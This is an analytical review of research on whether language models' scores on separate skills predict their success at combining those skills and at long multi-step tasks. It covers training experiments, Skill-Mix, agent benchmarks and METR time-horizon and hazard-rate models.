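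Models that fail a two-step question sometimes seem to complete the first step and go wrong afterwards. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models answered nearly all of the separate questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the combined ones. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

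The model may fail because the intermediate answer appears too late. If the layers that retrieve facts about Denmark come before the layer where "Denmark" appears, the model can't use those facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. Researchers copied a later layer's activations back into an earlier layer, which corrected the model's answers to up to 66% of the questions it had previously failed. The model had both facts but needed another pass through the layers. Writing out the intermediate answer also provides another pass, which may be why a chain of thought often helps.

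A simpler test is to supply the intermediate answer in the prompt. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) added facts to a model through a separate memory module. The model answered 13 of 50 two-step questions correctly without help and 27 when the prompt included the intermediate answer. Failing to retrieve that answer was therefore part of the problem, but the model still failed 23 questions when given it.

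### Can combining be another item on the list?

If a model has all the parts and can't put them together, an obvious solution is to add "combining" to the list and test it like any other skill. There is an argument that this can't work:

1. A list of independent atomic capabilities contains skills that an evaluator can test one at a time, and no test requires two of them.
2. Some models pass every test on the list and fail the whole, so the evaluator adds combining to the list.
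3. A test of combining has to give the model something to combine, so it requires at least two other skills.
4. If those skills are on the list, the test requires several listed skills at once. If they aren't, the evaluator has to add them, because otherwise a failure could be due to one of them.
5. So a list that includes combining is not a list of independent atomic capabilities.

The problem can also recur after the evaluator adds a test of combining skills. A model might pass that test and the tests of searching, editing and testing, and still fail to repair bugs. The evaluator would then have to add "combining search, editing and testing" to the list, but the test for that skill is bug repair, the task the list was meant to replace.

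The second premise is hard to reject. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, even perfect accuracy on atomic tasks can't rule out failure on compound ones. Compound tasks create situations that never arise in the atomic tests, such as having to choose between several steps that are ready at once.

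The argument's weak premise is the first, which requires that no test question needs two listed skills. That is only one meaning of "independent", and it is stricter than measurement requires. An evaluator could test combining by using parts so easy that the model never gets them wrong, or by supplying the results of the parts. Differences in the scores would then mostly reflect combining. Combining would also count as separate from the other skills in Sternberg's sense if training or prompting could change it without changing the others. The argument does show that no test can require only combining, but judging by the earlier examples, the same is true of arithmetic.

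The repetition is a more serious problem, and whether it stops depends on whether combining is a general trait. If it is, a model's results on a few composite tasks should predict how much its performance will drop on others, and the evaluator won't need a new item for each goal, as they would if the trait were specific to each combination.

In the block experiments, the best evidence that goal-directedness is a general trait is that the models ranked roughly the same on it across all four tasks. Two other measures gave similar rankings: how high a tower the models built when it kept falling, and how many times they measured a block when that was their only task. Some Gemini models were exceptions. Goal-directedness also differed from general ability, since the models with the best subtask scores were not consistently the most goal-directed.

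However, this evidence comes from eight models and one toy environment, and the four tasks share many subtasks. For example, three of them involve dividing blocks into two towers, so a model that can compare divisions but often doesn't would score poorly on all three. Similar rankings on these tasks don't show that such a model would also fail to use its skills when repairing software. The rankings are also for goal-directedness, which is supposed to be about using skills, and models might rank differently on a skill of combining.

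Other results suggest that the ability to combine steps is at least partly specific to the task. The gap in *AgentCoMa* nearly disappeared when both steps were arithmetic, and the failure rates in *Composition Collapse* depended heavily on the type of question. These differences don't rule out a general ability, because the same models could still be the best at combining steps on every task. But an evaluator with a single number for each model would also need to know how hard each combination is.

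Results from training experiments also conflict. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models in one study learned to compose functions through reinforcement learning and applied this skill in new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no such improvement unless the models' earlier training included some composed problems.

A better test would use composite tasks from unrelated fields, with no parts in common. The evaluator would predict each model's score on each task from its scores on the parts, then record how far the actual score fell short. If combining is a general trait, models that fall far short in one field should tend to fall far short in the others. Everitt and colleagues say that their measure would ideally cover hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields, but many real tasks will be difficult to include because the measure needs a formula that predicts the whole from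 its parts.

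## Does training one skill leave the others alone, and do skills learned apart combine?

To test whether two skills are separate, a training experiment is stronger than a comparison between models. Researchers test one model on geometry before and after training it on algebra. Any change beyond noise must come from the algebra training. Zhong and colleagues did something similar by adding instructions to prompts, but training changes the model itself.

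Researchers can also use training to test directly whether skills combine. They can teach a model two skills without ever showing them together, then give it a task that needs both.

### Training on one field of mathematics

The list of mathematical skills in *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* was meant to have minimal overlap between its items. To see how the four fields on the list affect each other, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on one field at a time and tested it on all four. These are the changes in its scores, in percentage points, on easy and then hard problems:

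| Trained on | Algebra | Analysis | Geometry | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | −0.3 / +4.5 | +8.1 / +5.0 | +8.4 / +5.6 | +3.9 / +8.9 |
| Analysis | +0.8 / +1.2 | +4.1 / −1.6 | +0.9 / +3.9 | −6.0 / +0.7 |
| Geometry | −0.9 / +2.9 | +2.1 / −7.0 | 0.0 / +4.1 | +0.7 / +7.5 |
| Topology | −0.8 / −0.8 | +3.8 / −7.3 | +4.4 / +3.7 | +1.6 / +5.7 |

The geometry column uses the starting scores from the paper's main results (57.3% and 51.9%). The paper's table of training effects has the topology scores in their place, apparently by mistake, so it shows a gain of 13.6 points on easy geometry from algebra training instead of 8.4.

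Even with this correction, algebra training helped analysis, geometry and topology more than training on those fields did, at both levels of difficulty. Geometry training did not improve the score on easy geometry and lowered the score on hard analysis by 7 points. The average change, ignoring direction, was 2.7 points in the trained field and 4.0 points in the others. If the fields were nearly independent in Simon's sense, the changes would be large in the trained field and small in the others.

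The researchers designed the skills not to overlap and sorted each problem into a single field, but a geometry problem can still require algebra, for example when finding an angle means solving an equation. This overlap can't fully explain why algebra training helped with geometry, though. In one of the paper's examples, the model made a false assumption about a figure before algebra training and correctly used central angles and isosceles triangles afterward. Algebra training may have improved something more general, such as careful reasoning.

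The fields could still be separable despite these results. Sternberg's criterion requires only that some change affects one skill and not the other, and fine-tuning on a whole field is an imprecise way to look for such a change. Some of the smaller effects may also be noise.

It is unclear whether a second model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, confirms the pattern, as the paper says it does. As labelled, geometry training raised that model's easy geometry score by 2.4 points and algebra training by only 1.2. But the main results give the starting scores for analysis and geometry the other way round. If the labels are switched, algebra training raised the easy geometry score by 2.8 points and geometry training lowered it by 0.8.

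The researchers also trained Qwen on the reasoning skills from their list. Practice at filling in missing parts of definitions raised its accuracy on formal reasoning from 34.4% to 53.5%, which they take as evidence that understanding concepts supports reasoning. But training on formal reasoning itself raised accuracy to 53.7%, and training on counterexamples raised it to 50.3%. Because the three gains are so similar, the most likely cause is something the kinds of training share, perhaps practice at giving answers in the expected form. The benefit also went only one way, as training on formal reasoning lowered the score for completing the conditions in a definition from 34.4% to 25.1%.

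### Skills that improve together

*Scaling Coding Agents via Atomic Skills* (2026) reports that joint reinforcement learning on five coding skills caused no interference between them, and that the gains carried over to composite tasks.

When a model trains on five skills at once and all five scores rise, that is good news for the developer, but it doesn't show that the skills are independent. Each score may have risen because of practice at that skill or at the other four, and transfer between skills is a form of dependence even when it helps. Someone who trained Qwen on all four mathematical fields together might see all four scores rise and not learn that training on algebra had caused most of the improvement. To find out, researchers would have to train on one skill at a time, or leave one out and see which scores are lower.

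### Learning the parts, then practising the whole

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, taught models to recall facts learned in training and, separately, to use new facts given in the prompt. They invented biographies so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. A question combining the two skills might ask what the business partner of a publication's chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the new editor, and the model must recall who the editor's business partner is and what that partner does.

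They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B either on the two skills separately or on combined questions. The table shows the model's accuracy on combined questions. A "relation" is a link such as "business partner of".

| Fine-tuned on | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | Includes a relation absent from all training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
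| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Models trained and tested on a single skill got 94% of the memory questions and 99% of the prompt questions right when the sequences were familiar. So the scores in the first row are low because learning the skills separately wasn't enough for the model to combine them reliably, not because the skills were hard to learn.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned both skills nearly doubled its scores at all three levels. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. The researchers also fine-tuned other models on 10% or 20% of the combined questions, which gave them about the same starting scores as the model with both skills. These models gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, so the starting score doesn't explain the difference. The pattern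 was similar in versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create a new skill if the model has the component skills. Their main evidence is that the original model never matched the trained one, even with 512 attempts per question. But 512 attempts can miss a rare success. If a model has a 0.01% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has only a 5% chance of solving it at least once in 512. Reinforcement learning might have made such rare successes common rather than created a new skill.

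Reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, so a model that almost never solves a composed problem has little to learn from. This may be why reinforcement learning failed in *Select and Improve* when the model's earlier training contained no composed problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model with both skills could already answer a quarter to a third of the combined questions.

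*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested whether models trained on single operations could combine them. The operations acted on stored data, such as inserting a value into a list or deleting one. Reinforcement learning on single operations alone often improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct's performance on them, but it barely helped with mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same asymmetry, as did Qwen in a small trial where it had to call software tools.

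The paper attributes the asymmetry to what each kind of training covers. Every sequence starts with a single operation, so a model that practises sequences also practises single operations. But the later operations in a sequence start from the results of earlier ones, and those results may be unlike anything in the single-operation training.

### Why skills learned apart stay apart

Sometimes the model performs only one skill and stops. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on two simple tasks: finding the next letter of the alphabet, and multiplying the number that represents a letter in computer code. On questions that needed both, the model was right only 3.6% of the time, and none of its answers contained the reasoning for both tasks.

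To fix this, they put random letters before the reasoning in some training examples, marked as earlier reasoning. The model learned to carry out a skill after other text, although still no training example contained both skills. During the test, a program added a marker after the first piece of reasoning so that the model would continue. Accuracy rose from 3.6% to 96.3%.

Other combinations gained much less. For joining letters and then finding the next one, the score rose from 60.9% to 63.3%. When the researchers trained a separate model on each skill and merged the two models' parameters, the method lowered the score on the same combination from 54.8% to 19.2%. On the MATH benchmark, the method raised accuracy from 44.6% to 46.5%. The program also requires the number of skills a question needs, so it supplies part of the plan.

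A similar problem occurs when the skills come from examples in the prompt. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, an asterisk before two words means to replace each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means to swap them. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each operation and a few of the combination.

The 12 open models tested did better with more examples of the combination in the prompt, but usually did worse with more examples of the single operations. They often applied only one operation to a combined question, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation.

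Labelling the steps improved accuracy. The researchers rewrote each single-operation example as part of a longer solution, with question marks in place of the missing step. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination, average accuracy across the 12 models was 64% with ordinary examples, 67% when the combined examples showed the intermediate result, and 73% with the labelled steps. The labels gave the best result for ten of the models. Both changes show the model where a skill belongs in the solution, which a list of separate skills does not.

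### Two versions of the same skill

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so learning one skill can overwrite another. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) avoids this by leaving the model unchanged and storing each skill in a block of 20 learned vectors, which go into the prompt in place of words. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328.

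The researchers used models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families with up to 7 billion parameters. When one prompt contained two blocks, no model averaged above 7.6% accuracy on either the digit tasks or a second set of record-editing tasks. When the model applied the first skill and then received its own output in a new prompt with the second block, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

Many of the blocks were fragile even without a second skill. An empty gap of 20 positions between a digit block and its input disabled 63 of the 66 blocks tested. But on two of the models, blocks trained to tolerate insertions still usually failed next to another skill, even though they worked next to random vectors of the same length and size.

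In a further experiment, the researchers retrained each digit skill next to the blocks for other skills, and median accuracy on those combinations rose to 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. When they replaced the partner blocks with new ones that had learned the same operations and scored at least 90% alone, median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Blocks that scored nearly the same alone were therefore not interchangeable, and no isolated test could have shown this.

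Training a block to repair a combination could also damage its original skill. After the researchers trained one block on eight combined examples, its median accuracy at its original task was between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and the block trained. When they also included examples of the original task, median accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 99.0%. The repairs rarely helped in combinations with new skills. In one set of skills, accuracy after repair averaged 90.4% on the combinations used in training and 10.4% on combinations with a new first skill.

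The same digit blocks worked almost perfectly with operations that the models already knew and that had appeared next to the blocks during training, so these results don't show that language models can't combine skills in one prompt. The results are about small blocks of vectors, and skills that a model learns through ordinary training may behave differently.

### More combinations than texts

These experiments teach a model a handful of skills. A large model may learn thousands from ordinary text, and training can't cover all their combinations. A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs, 41 billion sets of four and 8.3 trillion sets of five.

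Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that models can become competent at most combinations of skills without seeing them in training. They assume that understanding any text takes k skills, drawn at random from a long list. A model understands a text if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it. Its competence at a skill or pair of skills is its success rate on texts that need that skill or pair. The theory does not require specifying what the skills are or how a model combines them.

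Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share θ of all texts. If each text needs several random skills, the mistakes can't all be concentrated on texts that need a few particular skills in common. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have mistakes in at most a share βθ of their texts, for any α and β (with β > 1 and αβ < 1) that satisfy

kθ · D(αβ, α) > H(θ),

where H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ) and D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). With eight skills per text and mistakes on 10% of the texts, for example, at least 80% of the skills have mistakes in no more than about 31% of their texts.

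A better model might make mistakes on only 5% of the texts. If we join all the texts at random, two at a time, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text needs 16 skills, which we can group into eight random pairs. The numbers are the same as before, so the better model has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the weaker one had for single skills. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of its prediction errors. Another tenfold increase would extend the guarantee to sets of four skills.

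The argument makes strong assumptions. Mistakes on the multiple-choice questions must closely track the avoidable errors in predicting words, and the scaling law must continue to hold. Skills must also occur together at random, but in real texts long division nearly always appears with subtraction and hardly ever with irony. The guarantee also covers only most combinations, so an evaluator can't tell whether it covers the particular one they care about.

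A later theoretical paper, *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), links two skills if they occur together in at least one text, and assumes that a model can combine any skills connected by a chain of links. In a large random network with an average of c links per skill, the largest connected group contains a share γ of the skills, where γ = 1 − e^(−cγ). The chance that m randomly chosen skills all belong to this group is about γ^m. For five skills, this is 32% with two links per skill and 90% with four, so a modest amount of extra training text could make an ability seem to appear suddenly. But the experiments above cast doubt on the theory's assumption that a model can combine two skills because each has occurred with some third one.

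### Skill-Mix

Arora and Goyal later helped design a test of such combinations. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. The test picks a topic and k skills at random and asks for a text on that topic that uses all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills, and about 7.9 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic, so memorising answers is hardly practical.

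GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of three answers showed every skill and met at least two of the other three requirements: staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. All the models date from 2023.

| | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 70% | 55% | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60% | 25% | 13% | 16% | not tested |
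| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 5% | 1% | not tested | not tested |

The product rule alone could account for the decline in GPT-4's scores from three skills upwards, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 found larger combinations harder to handle. Suppose it had a 69% chance of showing each skill in any answer, independently of the others. It would then have shown every skill in at least one of three attempts on 70%, 54%, 40% and 29% of the prompts with three, four, five and six skills, which is very close to its actual scores. Only its score for two skills was clearly higher than this calculation predicts, which is 86%.

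Yu, Kaur and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's combinations were new. Let p be the average frequency of a skill in the training text, q that of a topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills occur independently, the share of combinations that the training text contains is at most

p^k × q × L.

OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers used RedPajama, a public collection of text, instead. After removing the most common skills, they put p at 1.44%, q at 0.22% and L at 50 billion. With these values, about 7% of five-skill combinations and 0.1% of six-skill combinations would appear in the training text. On a stricter version of the test that used only the rarer skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill prompts and 8% of the six-skill prompts. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in the training text, more than a third of its five-skill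 successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes would have been new combinations.

The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, and the researchers noticed that models tended to favour answers from their own family. Still, the six-skill result has a wide margin for error.

Smaller models did not combine skills so easily. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on texts that each showed a single skill. The model then earned full marks on 95% of prompts with one skill, 43% with two, 10% with three and 3% with four. The product rule predicts about 90% for two skills, so the separate chances of failing each skill don't fully explain these scores, unlike GPT-4's. The paper also found that models can learn to combine skills from texts that show two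 or three at once.

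## Do tests of single steps predict success on long tasks?

A Skill-Mix prompt asks for a few sentences, but office work can take dozens of steps, and small failure rates at each step add up. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital administration tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment, in simulated versions of a patient record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. Each task has a list of subtasks, such as finding a diagnosis code or attaching a document, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. In one setting, where Claude Opus 4.6 received a text listing of each page's buttons and fields plus general advice on using the sites, it passed 89.7% of the subtasks but only 51.9% of the tasks.

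The benchmark has 1,698 subtasks, an average of 12.6 per task. If the agent passed each subtask independently 89.7% of the time, the product rule predicts that it would complete only about 25% of tasks. It completed about twice as many, so the gap between its subtask and task success rates is smaller than the rule predicts. The rule would predict 52% if each task had six subtasks.

It did so because its failures were clustered. About 175 subtasks failed, all within the 65 failed tasks, an average of 2.7 per task. If the same failures had been scattered at random, about 100 tasks would have failed.

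Some bunching is expected when tasks differ, even if nothing links the subtasks within a task. Suppose half of the tasks had 5 subtasks and half had 20, all with an 89.7% chance of success. The agent would complete 35% of the tasks, compared with 26% if every task had 12.5 subtasks. Differences in difficulty matter more. If every task had 12.6 subtasks, and the chance of passing each one were 99% in half of the tasks and 80.4% in the other half, the average would still be 89.7%, but the agent would complete 47% of the tasks.

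Bunched failures can reverse the ranking of two agents. When both agents used their developers' own software for operating a computer, GPT-5.4 passed more subtasks than Claude Opus 4.6 (82.8% versus 78.4%) but completed fewer tasks (26.7% versus 36.3%). Claude's failures were more bunched, with more than four failed subtasks in each failed task, compared with about three for GPT-5.4.

Bedi and colleagues take the gap as support for their view that agents can often carry out individual steps but struggle to complete whole workflows. That description is accurate, but the gap doesn't show that the agents lack the skill of joining steps together. An agent with no trouble joining steps would have shown a larger gap if its failures on the subtasks were independent.

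### Subtask scores are not isolated tests

The 89.7% comes from subtasks that the agent attempted during full runs. Suppose an agent has to find a patient's insurance number and type it into a form. If it copies the wrong number from the record, it will fail the form subtask as well, even if it types that number correctly. An isolated test would supply the right number and show whether the agent can fill in the form.

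When subtask scores come from full runs, two conditions of the product rule hold automatically. The task succeeds exactly when all its subtasks do, and the success rates are already measured within the whole task. An evaluator only has to consider dependence between subtasks and differences between tasks. With isolated tests, the evaluator also has to consider whether the list of parts is complete and whether the agent does each part as well in a full run as it does alone.

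Scores from full runs can't show what the agent could do under better conditions, because earlier mistakes and long histories have already lowered them. Bedi and colleagues read Claude's runs and found that it often failed to write down details it would need later, avoided downloading and uploading files, and rarely went back to look for missed information. Any of these habits would lower several subtask scores at once.

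Steel.dev's leaderboard page for the benchmark, *HealthAdminBench* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6 a task score of only 14.8% when it had to work from screenshots, but reports scores above 90% for agents given step-by-step instructions for each task. If those scores are accurate, many of the failures came from not knowing what to do, since the agents could carry out the steps when told.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores on the page in June 2026, each completing 51.9% of the tasks. The older model's best result was the same, but this doesn't show a lack of progress, because Anthropic ran the newer models on its own version of the test with different agent software.

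### A comparison from robotics

*ATOM-Bench* does test skills alone before it combines them, though in robots. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained five control programs on human demonstrations of separate skills. Some were movements, such as pouring or stacking, and others were ways of following an instruction, such as choosing an object by its color. The researchers then tested the programs on 12 new combinations for each of two robots, with ten trials per combination. These are the results for the best program, Pi0.5:

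| Measure | One-armed robot | Two-armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Separate skills, partial credit | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| New combinations, partial credit | 30.4% | 42.6% |
| New combinations, full success | 15.8% | 16.7% |

The first and last rows are not directly comparable, because partial credit counts tasks that the robot only partly completed. Partial credit drops by 53 points for the one-armed robot and 37 for the other.

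Some of the separate skills were also weak. Pi0.5's average full-success rate was 46.2% for movements and 94.3% for instructions on the one-armed robot, and 45.0% and 71.4% on the two-armed one. For a task that combines one movement with two kinds of instruction, the product rule predicts 41% success on the one-armed robot and 23% on the two-armed one. These estimates are rough because the combinations may need easier or harder skills than average, but they suggest that weak skills account for much of the failure on the two-armed robot.

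Wu and colleagues calculate how much of the failure comes from combining the skills:

max(0, A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the average partial credit on the separate skills and C is the partial credit on the combination. They report averages of 73.7% and 56.8% for Pi0.5. But a robot can score well on this measure only if it does as well on the combination as on the average part. Suppose a task needs two all-or-nothing skills, each with an 80% chance of success. If they are independent, the robot succeeds 64% of the time, and the formula blames 44% of its failures on combination, although nothing went wrong in combining them.

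These results may not carry over to language models. Each program learned its 15 skills on a robot from 100 demonstrations apiece, none of which showed the tested combinations, whereas a language model has read texts that combine skills in many ways. Most of the robots' failures came from clumsy movement, choosing the wrong object or running out of time. A robot also can't easily undo a mistake such as spilling coffee beans, while a language model can write down an intermediate result and revise it.

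### A constant rate of failure

The steps of a longer task may not be known, but evaluators can often measure how long a person needs to complete it. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, summarises an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, provided it has not failed already. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

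S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is the product rule for a task made of many small steps, and it gives the same answer however finely someone divides the task.

The formula predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. Across six agents, Ord's curve has one adjustable number instead of two and fitted the success rates about as well as METR's, although he did not compare them formally.

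Human success rates did not fit the formula. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord says the formula predicts 6.25% at 12 hours, but it gives 6.25% at 6 hours and only 0.4% at 12, so people exceeded the prediction by even more than he says.

### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve in which the failure rate can change:

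S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as t increases. Hamilton found values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much this matters for agents that all have the same 50% horizon:

| Length of task | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
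| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Ord changed his mind because κ was below 1 for every model. In February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. But Hamilton's curve did not fit better than METR's, and the two give different estimates for very reliable performance. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's.

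Hamilton interprets the low values of κ as a sign that models get better as they work through a task. This doesn't follow, because differences in difficulty between tasks can also produce low values. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of them and 8 hours on the other half. It will complete 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 58% at one hour would give about 1% at eight. The overall failure rate seems to fall only because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

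Tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only 3% of tasks. In some other fields, length hardly predicts success, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left such benchmarks out of its main analysis.

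Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's type can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs give more information about this rate. If it is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, because the total exposure to failure is two hours in each case. If the two one-hour runs both succeed more often than the two-hour run does, the rate is rising.

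Zhao's analysis of METR's older data pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, the main analysis pointed to a rising rate for nine of ten models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. These conclusions also assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

### The same steps in a longer task

To test that assumption, Zhao gave models a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply its current number by the next item in one list and add the next item in the other. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version.

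Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Testing either model on the short task would have overestimated its accuracy on the same steps in the long one.

The longer lists seem to account for most of Qwen3's drop in performance, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. They accounted for about half of gpt-oss-20b's drop. Qwen3 wrote more tokens per step on the longer version (195 compared with 144), so its drop is not obviously due to putting less effort into each part of a larger task, as models sometimes do.

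Splitting the task helped. When Qwen3 received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate for each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, about as low as when the first 24 steps were the whole task. But someone had to supply the correct starting number. The evidence also comes from two fairly small models on one artificial task, and nobody has shown that the opening steps of METR's longer tasks are harder in the same way.

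### Do errors cause more errors?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tried to isolate execution, the ability to carry out a plan. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan, because each word determined the next step, or to know any facts beyond those in the dictionary.

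The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model has a constant chance p of getting each step right, it reaches 50% after

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At 99% per step, that is about 69 steps. To fall to 50% within 15, the model must average no more than about 95.5% per step, so its accuracy must have dropped after the nearly perfect start.

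The models were also almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Splitting the task into lookup and addition leaves out keeping track of the total, so testing those two skills separately could not have revealed the problem.

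Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversations so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even with no wrong answers in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers they inserted, the lower accuracy fell. A step counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the last total it had given, so starting from a wrong total doesn't alone explain the drop. The researchers suggest that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes is likely to be followed by more. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

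Reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation, so they worked out each turn afresh. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do even four without it, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did more than 100 and GPT-5 did 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. These are all 2025 models, and the result about earlier errors comes from one simple task.

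The researchers looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). This is weak evidence that errors cause further errors, because an agent may repeat a mistake when it still misunderstands the task. In that case, it would have made the second mistake even without the first.

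### Recovering from errors

An agent that notices its mistakes can do better than its error rate suggests. Suppose it makes a mistake on 2% of steps, independently, and any mistake that it doesn't correct ruins the task. If it never corrects any, it will complete 36% of 50-step tasks. If it corrects three-quarters of them, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and it will complete 78%. In general, with an error rate q, a correction rate r and n steps, the chance of success is

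(1 − q(1 − r))^n.

In this example, correcting three-quarters of mistakes has the same effect as making a quarter as many. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) lists the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons for longer time horizons.

Models don't always recover from mistakes, however. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check the running total before each new step, Gemma 3 did better in early turns but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Other agents repeat actions that have already failed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes a 2025 study of web agents whose success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came within a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops,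 even though they still had the information they needed.

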